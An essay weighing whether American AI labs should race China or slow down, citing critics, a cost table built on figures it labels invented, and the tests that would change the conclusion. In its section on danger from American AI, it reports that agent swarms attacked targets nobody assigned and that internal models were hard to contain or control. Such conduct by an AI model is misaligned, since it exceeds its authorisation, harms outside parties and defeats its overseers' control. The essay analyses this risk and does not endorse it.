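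People who agree that a lead in AI matters still disagree about how quickly it matters. Anthropic expects a government to put a new capability to military use "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless to an army, which needs years to absorb new technology. Each is probably right about different weapons. Anthropic's example is a model that finds software flaws, and such a model can be useful to hackers within days. Drones take longer because they need factories, trained units and supply lines.

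Bauschard, who accepts that the United States should keep up with China, makes this objection to Amodei at length. A country can lead in model scores, cyber defence, robotics or manufacturing, and different countries may hold these leads at the same time. Bauschard asks for a specific difference in capability that would let one side do something the other could not counter. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from technologies such as electricity by spreading them throughout their economies over decades, and that having the first or best version mattered less. In earlier work he found that China was much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. If he is right, a few months' delay at the frontier would do America little lasting harm.

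Ding's history is a less reliable guide if AI can do research by itself, because earlier technologies could not improve themselves. If he is right that widespread use matters most, and the AI+ policy works, China could gain an advantage even with models slightly worse than America's.

### What the critics say about racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A technology that powerful would be extremely hard to control, and a rival that saw itself losing would have a strong reason to attack before it was too late. It could also give whoever controlled it enough power to threaten democracy at home. They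 conclude that the race defeats its own purpose and that the United States and China would do better to cooperate, provided each can trust the other to do so.

The argument is hard to rebut for anyone who assumes the worst about a Chinese lead. If AI is weak enough to control easily, a lead of a few months is unlikely to let China dominate the world. If it is strong enough for that, building it in a hurry is dangerous for the builder. The argument does not rule out a middle range, where AI is strong enough to shift the military balance but still under control. Anthropic's concerns about hacking and drones seem to fall within that range.

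Bauschard sees the same tension in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but then assumes that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. That is a little unfair, because Amodei says Chinese projects would also risk losing control. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI development, if it thought American companies were close to a decisive lead. Chinese leaders could see the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants as a sign that they have little time left to act.

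Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect pacing to let China win misread its capabilities. The missile gap comparison captures the temptation to fill gaps in knowledge with alarming guesses, but it fits the facts less well. The Soviet Union had four long-range missiles when Americans feared hundreds, whereas Chinese companies publish models within months of the best American ones.

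Alarm can also make an agreement harder to reach. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), contends that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. The Patriot Post objects that Amodei's plan requires America to hold back before it knows whether China will. That is a real drawback, though a limited one as long as America slows down by no more than its lead. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose, since several of those who seem unable to resist the race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk.

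### The danger from American AI

The people who build American AI are among those most worried about it. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, when it began helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

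In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta. The statement says there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but does not call for a slowdown itself. By mid-September nearly 1,400 employees had signed, according to Leicht and Singer, who add that the science of verifying what a company is doing is still at an early stage. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

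On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, and others want training to stop. The signatures and the report come from people who chose to speak, so neither shows what most employees think. But these people have seen the models, and many would lose money if development slowed.

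The report also bears on the race with China. If the strongest American models are far better than the public ones, America is further ahead than the benchmarks suggest. If those models are too dangerous to release, continuing at full speed is more dangerous too. Both points favour slowing down. Accidents also cause delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower.

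### The threshold for full speed

Suppose that at full speed there is a 10 percent chance that an American company loses control of a system, with catastrophic results, and that pacing cuts this to 6 percent. Suppose also that pacing raises the chance of a clear Chinese lead from 3 to 8 percent. "The threat is real" now means that a Chinese lead would end in catastrophe, either because China used it to dominate other countries or because a Chinese company lost control of its own system. If each catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the average losses are these:

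| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 130 | 100 |
| Pacing | 140 | 60 |

Pacing has a regret of 10 if the threat is real, and developing at full speed has a regret of 40 if it is not. The action threshold is therefore 40/50, or 80 percent, and underestimating China is only a quarter as bad as overestimating it. Premise 2, that underestimating the rival is far worse, is false on these figures, because the harm from American AI is large and pacing adds only a little to the danger from China.

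The figures are invented, and the answer changes a good deal when they do.

| Change to the example | Threshold for full speed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Pacing raises the chance of a Chinese lead to 13% | 40% |
| Pacing raises the chance of a Chinese lead only to 5% | None: pace even if the threat is certain |
| Pacing cuts the chance of losing control only to 9% | 20% |
| Losing control of American AI is twice as bad as the Chinese catastrophe | None: pace even if the threat is certain |

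So the case for full speed depends mainly on how much pacing would help China and how much safer it would make American AI, and people rarely estimate either. The current gap in months between American and Chinese AI helps in estimating how much pacing would help China, but does not settle it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If companies wasted that time, there would be little reason for pacing, so someone who expects them to waste it can reasonably favour full speed, or stopping altogether if the remaining danger is large enough.

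### Whether the argument can respond to evidence

The argument for full speed can easily be framed so that no evidence counts against it. If Chinese models are close, America must hurry, and if they fall behind, America must not waste its lead. Anthropic says both that a close race would be dangerous and that 2026 may turn out to have been the "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. It uses these points to argue for export controls, but someone else could use them to argue for full speed whatever the size of the gap.

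Amodei's September rule is better in this respect, because a larger lead allows more slowing. But if American companies had no lead, the rule would not let them slow down at all, however dangerous their models had become. His promise in November to stop if safe development came to look impossible covers that case in principle, but it is incomplete as an exit condition because he does not say which finding would lead Anthropic to stop or who would judge it.

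Concealment is less of a problem than it was with Germany. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, and companies usually make money from a model by letting people use it. A hidden Chinese project is still possible, perhaps using smuggled chips. Someone with a threshold of 0.1 percent could cite a 1 percent chance of such a project indefinitely as a reason to keep working, but that chance makes no practical difference to someone whose threshold is 20 or 80 percent.

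The crackdown on distillation could show how much of China's AI progress depends on copying American models. If it stops the copying and Chinese models then fall nine months or more behind, much of their earlier progress depended on it, and pacing would be less risky than it looks. If they stay about three months behind, most of their progress is homegrown and the case for full speed is stronger. A planner could set a date for this test, such as the end of 2027, and would need to use fresh benchmarks and check that the copying had stopped.

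Other findings should strengthen the case for full speed:

- A Chinese model does something important that no American model can do, including the ones that American companies have not released.
- Huawei produces far more chips than the 2 percent of Nvidia's output that analysts expect for 2027.
- The Chinese government pools its companies' computing power in a single project.

A few weeks at the top of a public leaderboard should count for much less. The case for continuing should weaken if Beijing accepts outside evaluators or verifiable limits on training, if American companies lose control of their agents again, or if tests show that safety research gains on capabilities when companies slow down.

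An engineer at an American company can see how the company's own models behave in tests, but usually learns about Chinese models from benchmarks and from colleagues who may have reasons to exaggerate. So the engineer has better evidence about the danger the company creates than about the danger it says it is preventing. Someone who works on making models stronger might decide in advance to leave if the company fails to contain its best model and keeps scaling at full speed while independent tests still put China more than six months behind.
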